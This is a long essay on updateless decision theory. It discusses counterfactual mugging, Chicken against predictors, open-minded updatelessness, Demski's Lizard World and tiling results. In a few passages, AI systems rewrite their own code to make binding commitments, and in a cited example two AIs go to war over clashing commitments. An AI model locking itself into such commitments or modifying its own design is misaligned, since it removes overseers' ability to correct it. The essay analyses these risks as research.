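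Another option is to treat the two kinds of coin differently. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) proposed that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would lose the prize in games like cousin_it's. The commenter accepted this loss because such games are probably rare. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between calculation and observation, and that other agents might gain by ignoring the distinction.

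### Whether paying is a mistake

A commenter on Nesov's post gives one argument for paying by asking the reader to imagine that the coin landed heads. Omega tells you that you would have had $10,000, but it could see that you would have refused to pay after tails. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays, and the only way to be that kind of person is to pay when the coin lands tails.

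Another commenter recast the game as a lottery. A company is selling its last two tickets at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would agree that they owe Bob $100. But others pointed out that people have reasons to stay on good terms with a neighbour that they don't have with Omega. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't repay him for a losing one.

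More generally, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out, an agent that chooses among whole policies can always pick the one an updater would follow, but an updater can't always follow the best policy. The agent that chooses a policy therefore never does worse in expectation under the prior. However, someone who has just seen tails may ask why the prior is still the right distribution to use.

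Consistency alone doesn't answer this. An agent that uses what philosophers call sophisticated choice predicts what it will do later and plans around it. It knows that it will refuse to pay after tails, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. In the discussion of Soto's post, Wei Dai replied that if the agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become one that pays. That is a defect if a good decision theory should recommend itself, but not if it only needs to avoid broken plans.

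Some agents that update would also pay. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, then an agent that Omega asks for money can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the simulated agent after heads. With tails at 1 per cent, it should be 99 per cent confident that it is the simulation. If it also cares about how much money the real agent ends up with, it will pay up to $990,000, the same limit as the updateless agent. This reasoning fails if Omega predicts in some other way, for example by proving a theorem about the agent's program.

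Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, rejects the complaint. In reply to Soto, he wrote that the updateless agent denies that doing what is best in the branch it turned out to be in "was ever the principle of rational choice". On this view, the $990,000 is the cost of a good policy in one of the branches where the agent has to carry it out. Soto agreed that anyone who only wants to maximise expected value under a fixed prior should be updateless. But he doubted whether this is a good description of rational choice in a complicated world, where a prior will leave a lot out and an agent that never revises it may do worse on average.

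Demski makes a similar point in an imagined conversation. His opponent says that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only when it has a good reason. Demski agrees, provided that one trusts the prior, but he distinguishes "prior reason" from "good reason". The usual description of the game stipulates that the coin is fair, but a real agent has to get its weights from somewhere.

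The opponent replies that an agent must trust its own prior, because its prior is the most accurate description of the world it can give. Demski responds that people often trust beliefs they don't yet have. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be better next year, without knowing what those beliefs are. The opponent says that her present prior can allow for this by treating the better beliefs as something she might observe. Demski doubts that a prior can always allow for every set of beliefs that might replace it.

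Demski then supposes that people want to give an AI their own prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. The AI could work out which one is right, but if it kept both at 50 per cent for ever, it might do something catastrophic by the standards of the right one. The opponent agrees that the AI should update on this question. Demski says that people are in the same position, because they are still finding out which prior they endorse.

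Whether an updateless agent should pay also depends on what else is in its prior. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega. With Nesov's amounts, the agent should refuse to pay if No-mega has more than about 33 per cent of the combined weight on Omega and No-mega. In the discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one reply was that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Another was that No-mega should be ruled out, because thought experiments are meant to test one feature of a theory.

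I think Demski is right that the sacrifice is only as good as the prior. Suppose Omega plays with a hundred agents, all of which give tails a weight of 1 per cent, and asks each for $900,000 if the coin lands tails. If the coin does land tails one time in a hundred, then on average one agent pays $900,000 and the other 99 collect $990,000 between them. All of them would have agreed to this in advance. But if the coin always lands tails, the same reasoning leads all hundred to pay, for a total of $90 million, and nobody collects anything.

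A small weight on the truth can still prevent this if the evidence comes early enough. Suppose the agents had given a weight of one in a thousand to a coin that always lands tails, and the rest to the 1 per cent coin. Without further evidence, they would pay up to about $900,000. Now suppose they first watch five tosses, all tails, and Omega's payment after heads depends on what they would do if those five tosses were followed by another tails. The five tosses occur in both of the worlds that Omega's game connects, so worlds with different early tosses drop out of the sum, as they did in the ordinary bet. The 1 per cent coin would almost never produce five tails in a row, so the agents will now pay at most about a tenth of a cent. The sixth toss, which Omega asks about, has no such effect, because by definition the agents don't see it land tails in the heads world.

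## A game of Chicken against an opponent who may never swerve

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies a version in which one driver, Alice, faces an opponent who predicts her perfectly. The predictor moves first, either driving straight on ("daring") or swerving. Alice sees his move and then makes hers.

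The predictor may be normal or crazy. A normal predictor foresees how Alice would respond to each of his moves and does what is best for himself. He swerves if she would respond to a dare by daring, and he dares if she would respond by swerving. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. Alice does best to dare if he swerves, so the only hard part of choosing her policy is deciding what to do if he dares.

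She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash:

| Alice's answer to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility if crazy has 5% | Expected utility if crazy has 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the crazy predictor has a prior weight of p, a policy of daring is worth −10p and a policy of swerving is worth −1. Swerving is better when p is above one tenth, so that is the protection threshold for the crazy world. The formula from Omega's game gives the same number, since daring, compared with swerving, gains 1 in the normal world and loses 9 in the crazy one.

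### A crash that Alice saw coming

Suppose Alice gives the crazy predictor a weight of 5 per cent. Her best policy is to dare, and the predictor dares too. A normal predictor would have foreseen her answer and swerved, so this one must be crazy. She would now lose 1 by swerving and 10 by daring, but she follows her policy and crashes. She does so even though she gave this world a weight 50,000 times as large as one in a million and has conclusive evidence that she is in it.

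An updater would swerve, because by then the predictor has already made his move. But a normal predictor foresees this and dares, so the updater loses 1 to both kinds of predictor. Since both kinds dare against a driver who will swerve, she still thinks after the dare that this one is 95 per cent likely to be normal. The dare would prove that he never swerves only if her policy were to ignore it, because a normal predictor would then swerve.

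This is why the evidence doesn't help Alice the way 36 heads helped the agent betting on a coin. The coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent's policy was, but if Alice changes her policy to swerve in response to a dare, normal predictors start daring too, and she loses 1 in a world with 95 per cent of the prior weight.

Evidence that a normal predictor could not produce would help Alice. Suppose every crazy predictor carries a medical certificate of its condition, and no normal predictor can get one. Alice can then plan to swerve only when someone with a certificate dares. She loses nothing against normal predictors, so any positive weight on the crazy one is enough to protect her. If some normal predictors have a certificate by mistake, they will exploit the plan by daring. With a weight of 5 per cent on the crazy predictor, the plan is still worthwhile as long as fewer than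 about 47 per cent of normal predictors have a certificate. With a weight of one in a million, the limit is about nine in a million. If normal predictors can forge certificates whenever they like, the certificates don't help Alice.

Macé and colleagues' "crazy" predictors include any who dare because they wrongly expected Alice to swerve. If predictors make this mistake more than one time in ten when Alice is committed to daring, she should swerve instead. Macé and colleagues also suggest that in more realistic bargaining, the other side may have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered.

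### An opponent Alice never imagined

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She is certain that her policy of daring will make him swerve, but he dares too. Macé and colleagues call her unaware of the crazy predictor, which is different from thinking him unlikely. They compare this to discovering a rule halfway through a board game. In their model, his dare makes her think of the crazy predictor, although they note that she might instead wonder whether her senses had deceived her.

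If Alice is *closed-mindedly updateless*, she ignores the new possibility and keeps to her plan. This is dynamically consistent, but she crashes. Sometimes it isn't clear what keeping to the plan would mean. If the newly discovered rule makes the planned action impossible, a closed-minded agent has to improvise, perhaps by finding the closest policy it can still carry out.

If Alice is *open-mindedly updateless*, she works out what weight she should have given the crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of him. She then follows the policy that is best under this revised prior among those consistent with her past actions.

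Revising the prior in this way differs from applying Bayes' rule, which would leave the crazy predictor's weight at zero. Alice has to set the new weight as if the game had not begun, so she can't put it near 100 per cent because she has just seen a dare.

If she thinks the two kinds of predictor should have started out equally likely, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. Macé and colleagues give equal weights as an unrealistic example. They say it would be slightly more realistic to consider what might have produced such opponents, such as an evolutionary process that favours a taste for crashing. If she does this and concludes that the crazy predictor's starting weight should have been 5 per cent, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes, like the Alice who considered that predictor from the beginning.

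Open-mindedness therefore helps when Alice's prior left out a possibility, but not by itself when the prior gave that possibility a low weight. Alice would also have to decide that the low weight was a mistake, which open-minded updatelessness allows. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the originators of open-minded updatelessness explains that an agent can revise its prior either by becoming aware of new possibilities or by "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. If reflection raises Alice's weight from 5 per cent to 15 per cent, daring is worth −1.5 and she swerves. If it raises the weight only to 8 per cent, daring is worth −0.8 and she still crashes.

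Not much determines what the new weight should be. Under one popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, the possibilities you already knew about should keep their relative weights, but the rule doesn't directly limit the weight of the new one. Macé and colleagues also cite an objection that a new possibility can be relevant to how the old ones compare. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, likewise finds that our response to a new possibility is much less constrained than our response to new evidence. So two open-minded drivers could see the same dare and think of the same explanation but give it different weights, and only one might swerve.

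Alice could prepare by reserving some weight for "something I haven't thought of". Many philosophers regard such catch-all propositions as defective, but de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against them fails and that ordinary Bayesianism can handle growing awareness. But if Alice reserved 5 per cent and takes the crazy predictor's weight only from that reserve, he gets at most 5 per cent, and she crashes. She could reserve more, but a prior can give at most nine separate possibilities more than a tenth each.

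### How a normal predictor can exploit an open mind

Suppose that once Alice thinks of the crazy predictor, she decides his starting weight should have been 20 per cent, which makes swerving the better policy. But a normal predictor can foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors, revise her prior and swerve, so he dares. He would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the agent's revised policy then does worse against that adversary than its old one would have. Alice meets both conditions, because her old policy gets 0 against a normal predictor and her new one gets −1.

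The paper defines two kinds of open-minded agent. An *ex ante optimal* agent always follows the policy that is best under its revised prior. An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless this would let someone exploit it, and then it keeps to a policy it found acceptable before its awareness grew. If Alice's revised prior gives the crazy predictor a probability of 20 per cent, the ex ante optimal Alice swerves, for an expected utility of −1, while the unexploitable Alice dares, for −2.

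No policy achieves both aims here. Either kind of predictor can make a dare that leads Alice to think of crazy predictors, and she must respond the same way to both. If she swerves, normal predictors exploit her. If she dares, her policy is bad by her own revised standards, and she will find this out in practice, because meeting a crazy predictor is what makes her revise them. The two aims conflict whenever an adversary can reveal something that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour and the change is still right on average over all the worlds in the revised prior.

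Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version, and the model supports their preference. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and assigned them a probability of 20 per cent, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have dared against her anyway. So the open-minded Alice does no worse than if she had thought of everything in advance, even though a normal predictor exploits her.

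But open-mindedness gives other people a reason to surprise her. A normal predictor gains by behaving in a way she has never considered, provided she would then give that behaviour enough weight. Macé and colleagues leave open when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded to prevent this, but they think it would need at least one of three reasons: staying open-minded might take more computation, it might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or other agents might respond better to a closed mind. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

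### Racing to commit first

If the predictor is an ordinary driver who also wants to commit, each driver has a reason to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can lead agents to commit too early. It concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and will itself give in to a credible threat, so when two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

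Here, an agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. Even thinking carefully about the other driver can be a disadvantage, because you might work out that he has already committed, and then you would want to swerve. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Becoming updateless is an extreme case of this, which Kokotajlo likens to making many commitments at once.

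Suppose two drivers each think there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will dare no matter what. By the arithmetic above, each commits to daring, and they crash. Both calculated correctly, but each was the crazy predictor that the other had thought unlikely. A driver who sets a prior before thinking about how other drivers reason is likely to underestimate the chance of meeting such an opponent, because the reasoning that leads one driver to commit to daring leads others to do the same.

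Kokotajlo worries about this happening between advanced AI systems, which could bind themselves simply by changing their own code. In one example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they have slightly different ideas of a fair division. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless soon after he learned of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

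The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, is working on a way to make such crashes less harmful. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The rough idea is to make conflict less harmful while everyone goes on bargaining as if it were as harmful as before.

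In Alice's game, the drivers might agree in advance to replace a crash with a fine of 2 each, but to drive as if they would still lose 10 in a crash. With a 5 per cent prior on the crazy predictor, Alice would still dare, and if neither swerved she would lose 2 instead of 10. This would work with a predictor who had committed himself never to swerve, but not with one who wants to crash. They would also have to agree before anyone makes a commitment that rules the agreement out, and the agenda is largely about preventing such commitments.

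A commenter on the agenda thought smart agents would solve the problem without help, by adopting a policy that makes threats unprofitable. The reply was that the other agent may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. It is then too late to deter that agent, just as it is too late for Alice to deter a crazy predictor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions getting AIs to think about open-minded decision theory as a possible addition to this work.

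### Learning against commitment

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the difficulty is unavoidable. Letting your action depend on information helps you respond to the facts, but it also gives some control over your action to anyone who can foresee your response and influence that information. For example, a driver who swerves whenever she is dared will never crash, but normal predictors will always dare her.

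Soto argues that an agent doesn't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is updateless.

The trade-off would disappear if the agent could foresee every use of the information. Suppose you might play Omega's game with a digit of π, and your only other use for the digit will be to answer a quiz question. You could plan to calculate the digit for the quiz and then forget it. But agents usually don't know which situations they will face, or even what they could learn.

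Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the agent must instead choose how far to let its future actions depend on future information. But different priors will favour different choices, and two agents that chose differently may end up in conflict.

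Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake too much on one belief. Suppose a gambler has a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet, and a win pays as much as the stake. To maximise expected wealth, the gambler should stake everything every time. After ten bets, expected wealth is about six times the starting amount, but the gambler has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left. A Kelly bettor, who chooses stakes to maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth, would stake 20 per cent of their money each time. After six wins in ten bets, the Kelly bettor has about 22 per cent more money than at the start. Soto suggests that updaters may likewise outlast updateless agents, because they don't bet everything on their priors being right.

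If a crash ended Alice's driving career and one predictor in twenty were crazy, she would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 games. But an updateless Alice can account for this by giving a crash a lower utility. If a crash meant losing 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent. The comparison with gamblers is stronger if Alice's weights are wrong, because the same error affects every game. Soto also points out that updaters may lose most of their resources to exploitation, and thinks it is unclear which kind of agent would last longer.

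Repeated games can also help an updateless agent with a small weight on the truth. Suppose Alice plays 21 different predictors, each of whom cares only about his own game. She gives 99 per cent weight to a world where one predictor in twenty is crazy, and 1 per cent to a world where one in five is. She dares in the first 20 games and crashes in five of them, at fairly even intervals. This record is about 78 times as likely if one predictor in five is crazy as if one in twenty is. The last predictor had no influence over this record, so Alice can safely let her final move depend on it. Among the worlds with this record, the last predictor has about a 12 per cent chance of being crazy, which is above the threshold, so her best policy is to swerve. After only four crashes, the chance would have been about 7 per cent, and she would have dared.

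One commenter on Soto's post suggested that a driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight should go straight too, but with just enough probability to make him regret his commitment. This would help Alice a great deal. Suppose a normal predictor has the same payoffs as she does, and can foresee the probabilities in her policy but not the result of a random choice. If she answers a dare with an 11 per cent chance of daring, he expects −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so he swerves. Against a crazy predictor, she gets about −2 on average instead of −10. If the probability of a crazy predictor is 5 per cent, this policy is worth about −0.1, compared with −0.5 for always daring.

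However, the protection threshold rises to a weight of about 50 per cent on the crazy predictor. Below that, the random policy does at least as well as always swerving, which is worth −1. Alice loses much less in the crazy world on average, but she now accepts a loss there at weights that would previously have made her swerve.

Soto had a different objection to the compromise. Once Alice knows that the other driver will go straight, she needs some reason to risk a crash, such as caring about fairness for its own sake. The other driver may also have a different idea of fairness and punish Alice for acting on hers. Whether the threat of a crash works depends on what each driver believed when choosing a policy.

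Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness leaves the trade-off in place and only helps agents decide which partial commitments look safe. A defender replied that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded might be harmful, and that reason has enough weight, open-minded updatelessness itself recommends that the agent close its mind. If the agent knows of no such reason, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded does more harm than good.

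In the discussion of his own essay, Demski suggested that an agent facing a series of similar decisions could be updateless in some and learn from the evidence in others, getting some of the benefits of both. A commenter replied that this spreads the trade-off over many decisions without removing it from any of them. Demski saw no conflict between the two views, since he was mainly concerned with repeated situations. In a single game against one predictor, Alice can't spread the trade-off across decisions.

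## Lizard World and the cost of a broad prior

Alice's prior covered only two kinds of predictor, and the coin in Omega's game can land only two ways. A real agent would need a prior over far more worlds, because nobody could tell it in advance which problems it would face. Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that such a prior can make an updateless agent give wrong answers even to the problems it is supposed to solve.

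An updateless agent is usually said to pay Omega. Demski thinks that for a realistic agent, this depends on three assumptions: the agent has existed for a while and learned a fair amount about the world, it has seen enough evidence to be confident that it is playing Omega's game, and nothing else in its prior would sway its decision. Demski finds the last assumption implausible. An updateless agent's answer to Omega depends on every world where that answer matters, and some of those worlds may not contain Omega.

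### What the lizards have to offer

Suppose the agent's prior gives 50 per cent to being on Earth and 50 per cent to being in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They know the agent's policy, and they reward the agent if it would act on Earth as an updater would. An updater on Earth wouldn't change its behaviour to earn a reward from lizards, but the lizards disregard this difference.

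On Earth, Omega plays its game with a fair coin and Nesov's amounts. If R is the lizards' reward, the agent has three worlds to consider:

| World | Prior weight | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, heads | 25% | $10,000 | $0 |
| Earth, tails | 25% | −$100 | $0 |
| Lizard World | 50% | $0 | R |

Paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth half of R, the lizards' reward, so the agent refuses if R is more than $4,950. It refuses even when it knows that it is on Earth and that no lizard will reward it there. If the coin lands heads, the agent misses out on $10,000.

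With a smaller weight on Lizard World, the lizards have to offer more. If their world has weight q and the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth, the agent refuses when

R > ((1 − q)/q) × $4,950

The reward has to be about $4.95 million at a weight of 0.1 per cent, and about $4.95 billion at a weight of one in a million. The formula is the same as in Omega's game, with Lizard World replacing the world where the coin landed heads.

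The lizards could reward any other behaviour just as well. Suppose the agent gives them a weight of 0.1 per cent, and they reward agents that never bet on coins. The agent valued its policy for the ordinary coin bet at only 9.4 cents, so a reward of about $94 is enough to make it decline the bet even after 36 heads, as it did when the bookmaker charged a dollar for having such a policy. The small weight on a biased coin was enough to make the agent bet when no other world's payoff depended on the bet, but it gives the policy so little value that an unlikely reward in another world can outweigh it.

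### Why a broad prior makes this likely

An updater needs a broad prior because it can't learn that it is in a world it gave no weight to. Demski's example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with short programs. Each extra bit in a world's shortest program roughly halves that world's weight. If Lizard World's shortest program is ten bits longer than Earth's, Lizard World has about a thousandth of Earth's weight.

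Under such a prior, Earth's weight is tiny too, but the formula depends only on the ratio between the two weights. If Earth and Lizard World each have a weight of one in a trillion, the lizards need to offer $4,950, just as they did at 50 per cent each.

Demski concludes that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably not learn, because it will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards". The agent still remembers what it has seen and can forecast as well as anyone, but it may fail to act on its observations.

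More observations can make this worse. Every toss of a fair coin halves the total weight of the worlds that match the agent's history. In an ordinary bet this does no harm, because all the worlds that matter to the decision match the history and their weights shrink together. Lizard World keeps its full weight because it doesn't have to match the history. After one particular sequence with 36 heads, the prior value of betting is only about 0.00002 cents. If Lizard World has a weight of 0.1 per cent, lizards who care only about that sequence could stop the bet by offering about 0.02 cents.

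A prior that favours short programs offers some protection. A program for lizards who care about one sequence of 40 tosses has to specify the sequence, which takes about 40 bits and divides their weight by about a trillion. They would then have to offer about $250 million. But lizards with a simple rule, such as "never bet on coins", avoid this penalty. In the discussion of his essay, Demski pointed out that the lizards might reward behaviour in many worlds, in which case their program wouldn't need to single out Earth.

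He added that an upper limit on utility might help, because lizards who reward behaviour in many worlds would have less to offer for behaviour on Earth. The limit could still fail if the lizards reward only agents that refuse every mugging in every other world, since an agent would then lose the whole reward by giving in once on Earth.

Another commenter replied that worlds with opposite rewards might cancel out. Demski doubted that everything would cancel but admitted that he had overstated his case. He claimed instead that an agent whose broad prior wasn't designed with this problem in mind will probably face many situations where such worlds influence it more than its knowledge of its own world does.

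### Gods in an updater's prior

Wei Dai asked why this should be a special problem for updateless agents. A Bayesian might start out fairly confident that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. It would avoid apples all its life, and updating wouldn't help, because nothing it saw before it died would be evidence against this god.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that something similar can happen with a prior that gives weight to every computable world. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of its weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world produces the same observations that the rest of the prior predicts,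 so the evidence never counts against that world.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rest of the prior has about 1 per cent of the weight. Disobeying is then worth at most about 0.01, and the agent will obey as long as it expects more reward than that from obeying. If its task is to predict a string of bits, it might get only one in three right for ever, although random guessing would get half right. Leike and Hutter regard priors like this as unnatural, but Bayes' rule does not exclude them.

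Demski agreed that updaters have this problem, but replied that updateless agents have it too, and that Lizard World is a further problem that is harder to fix. An updater has several defences against gods. A hypothesis about a god also makes predictions, so evidence can count against it. A prior that favours simple hypotheses can penalise the god for being complicated, or at least make it respond sensibly to evidence. People can also correct the agent directly by telling it that it expects too much from avoiding apples.

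Suppose an apple is worth 1, the god's reward for avoiding apples is worth 1,000, and the god starts with a weight of 50 per cent. At first, the agent avoids apples. Then it finds evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if there is no such god. For an agent that updates, the god's probability falls to about one in 10,000, so the expected reward falls to about 0.1 and the agent starts eating apples. An updateless agent would do the same, because this god rewards only what the agent actually does in the god's own world, which makes the decision an ordinary bet.

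The dogmatic prior has the same weakness for an updating agent and an updateless one. If either agent ever disobeys by accident and still gets a reward, that outcome rules out the threatening world, and the agent can then act on this evidence.

An updater that sees it is on Earth drops Lizard World from its calculations. An updateless agent still counts Lizard World at its prior weight, whatever it sees, because the lizards' reward depends on what its policy does on Earth. Correction from other people is another observation, and the lizards can reward the agent for ignoring that too. Demski saw no particular reason for a simple prior to exclude such worlds.

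Dai thought a reasonable prior would solve both problems, since it would presumably give these gods little weight. He wasn't sure that priors are merely subjective, and thought that working out what they should contain is a task for philosophy. He therefore thought Demski's examples didn't show much about learning. Demski agreed that the philosophical questions are closely related to his own.

Dai's remedy would work, but an updateless agent needs a much more accurate prior than an updater does. In the two-headed coin case, an updater whose prior was a thousand times too small needed only ten more heads to make up for it. If an updateless agent gives Lizard World a probability of one in a thousand when it should have given one in a million, the lizards can change its behaviour for $4.95 million instead of $4.95 billion, and no later observation will raise the price. The prior has to get the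 ratios roughly right in advance for every world where enough depends on what the agent does.

The imagined opponent in Demski's essay also wants a carefully chosen prior, and would give an AI exactly the one that people have. He argues that a broader prior would make the AI sacrifice things for worlds that people don't believe in, and that a better-informed one might make it refuse trades that people would endorse. Demski again answers that people are still finding out which prior they endorse.

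### Worlds that are too expensive to think about

Another commenter suggested that limits on computing power make Lizard World negligible. An agent with limited time should first consider worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse. Lizards with similar limits would have little reason to spend time analysing Earth. Lizards with vastly more computing power could do it easily, but the agent couldn't work out what they wanted, so they would gain nothing from trying to influence it. The commenter concluded that only a narrow set of other possibilities matters in practice, such as different outcomes of real dilemmas involving people on the same planet.

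This is a good description of how a limited agent might behave, and it may be enough to protect one from complicated lizards, but it works less well against simple ones. To reward agents that never bet on coins, the lizards need to know only whether the agent ever does so, and they may be able to read that from its program without simulating Earth. The agent can also understand such a rule quickly.

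Ignoring a world changes the agent's policy in the same way as giving that world zero weight. If the agent chooses which worlds to ignore after it has seen Earth, because lizards then seem far-fetched, it has in effect updated. If it chooses beforehand, it needs the kind of well-chosen prior that Dai had in mind.

### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposed two definitions of learning for an updateless agent. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent updated on everything it had actually observed by time n.

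An agent satisfies *Learning-UDT* if, for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. Apart from a limited period of disagreement with each, its decisions must be optimal under P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on all at once, rather than switching from one to the next.

In problems without cross-world dependence this is easy to satisfy, because updating doesn't change which action is best.

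Lizard World can make Learning-UDT impossible to satisfy. Suppose Omega comes every week with a new coin, and the lizards pay more than $4,950 for each week in which the agent's policy would refuse. If P₀ gives the two worlds equal weight, the best policy under P₀ is to refuse every week, forever. Once the agent has observed that it is on Earth, the best policy under the updated probabilities is to pay for every later coin. No agent can do both, so no agent with this prior can satisfy Learning-UDT. The condition mainly tests whether the prior allows learning.

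*Eventual Learning* changes the decision rule instead. At each time t, the agent acts as an updateless agent would with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. In the paper's earlier example, where the agent stopped paying Omega for the same old coin after 52 weeks, f(t) was one year behind t.

In the weekly game with lizards, an agent with a one-year delay would refuse Omega for the first year. It would then update on having arrived on Earth, drop Lizard World, and start paying for each week's new coin. Demski wants an agent like this, which stops obeying the lizards but still benefits from Omega's offers.

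The speed of updating matters, though. If f(t) = t, the agent updates on everything immediately and never pays. If the delay is a thousand years, the agent may obey the lizards for its whole life. Demski has in mind a speed slow enough that an agent playing repeatedly with new coins can learn to pay, but he gives no rule for choosing it.

He left open whether an ordinary updateless agent could have a prior rich enough to learn about problems like Omega's and still satisfy Learning-UDT.

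### Limiting what one world can ask of another

One way to look for such a prior is to assume that cross-world dependence is bounded. Suppose the lizards care only about the agent's first ten years on Earth. After that, nothing it does on Earth affects Lizard World, so using P₀ leads to the same decisions as using the updated probabilities. The agent loses only ten years of Omega's offers. If every world in the prior depends only to a limited extent on what the agent does elsewhere, the agent can eventually act on what it has learned.

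Demski's imagined opponent objects that the limit may not hold in reality. Unless there is some reason why worlds can't depend on each other forever, the opponent says, Demski is "simply advising people to be delusional". Demski concedes that Lizard World could exist, as could an Omega that returns every week because of one old coin.

The objection is stronger for anyone who accepts Cromwell's rule, which requires giving some weight to anything that isn't a logical contradiction, including lizards with an endless interest in Earth. Making that weight tiny would stop the lizards from controlling decisions where a lot is at stake on Earth, but they could still control minor ones forever. An agent might therefore have to choose between following Cromwell's rule and being sure that it will eventually act on its evidence.

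Demski defends the assumption by comparing it with one that researchers make about traps, which are mistakes an agent can never recover from. An agent that learns by trying things out can't be sure of doing well if one of its experiments might kill it. To study learning, researchers may have to assume there are no deadly traps, though nobody believes this is true of the real universe. A limit on cross-world dependence might be a useful simplification of the same kind. A later review of the essay also compared the two problems and concluded that no agent can both learn and stay perfectly faithful to its prior.

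Demski also suspects that limited agents might satisfy the assumption without trying. Cross-world dependence exists for an agent only if the agent believes in it. For example, Omega's offer matters because the agent thinks that Omega's prediction matches what the agent would do. An agent with a finite mind can hold only finitely many such beliefs at a time, but it could keep adopting new ones forever.

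### Would an updateless agent keep its own design?

The opponent has another argument, about Eventual Learning. An agent that could alter its program before it saw Earth would remove the one-year delay, as in the game with the repeated toss, but this time because the lizards' rewards count for more than Omega's under P₀. The opponent takes this as a reason to be updateless from the start.

In 2024 Demski answered that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would keep its own design either. He suspected that one with a broad prior would rewrite itself out of ignorance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved some first results on the question in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that a design "tiles" if an agent with that design has no motive to change it.

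Their simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies. It assumes a fair world, meaning one where an agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. An agent in a fair world may lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself.

The proof compares two policies. In one, a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron and then behaves differently. In the other, it only pretends to use the soldering iron, then behaves in exactly the same new way. The two look identical from outside, so in a fair world they are worth the same, and the robot has nothing to gain from real rewiring.

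Demski's lizards are fair in this sense, because they reward a policy and not the reasoning behind it. The theorem therefore applies to an updateless agent in his example, which has no reason to alter its design and goes on refusing Omega to please the lizards. So the fact that a design tiles doesn't show that its prior is good. If the lizards rewarded only agents whose programs really apply Bayes' rule, the world would be unfair, and the agent might want to rewrite itself as an updater before it saw anything.

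Demski and colleagues found this theorem unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet predict. They therefore studied UDT 1.0, Dai's earlier version, which chooses one action at a time. They proved that a UDT 1.0 agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but only under much stronger assumptions. For example, each modification can change only one entry in the policy, and the agent's choices in different situations can't interfere with each other.

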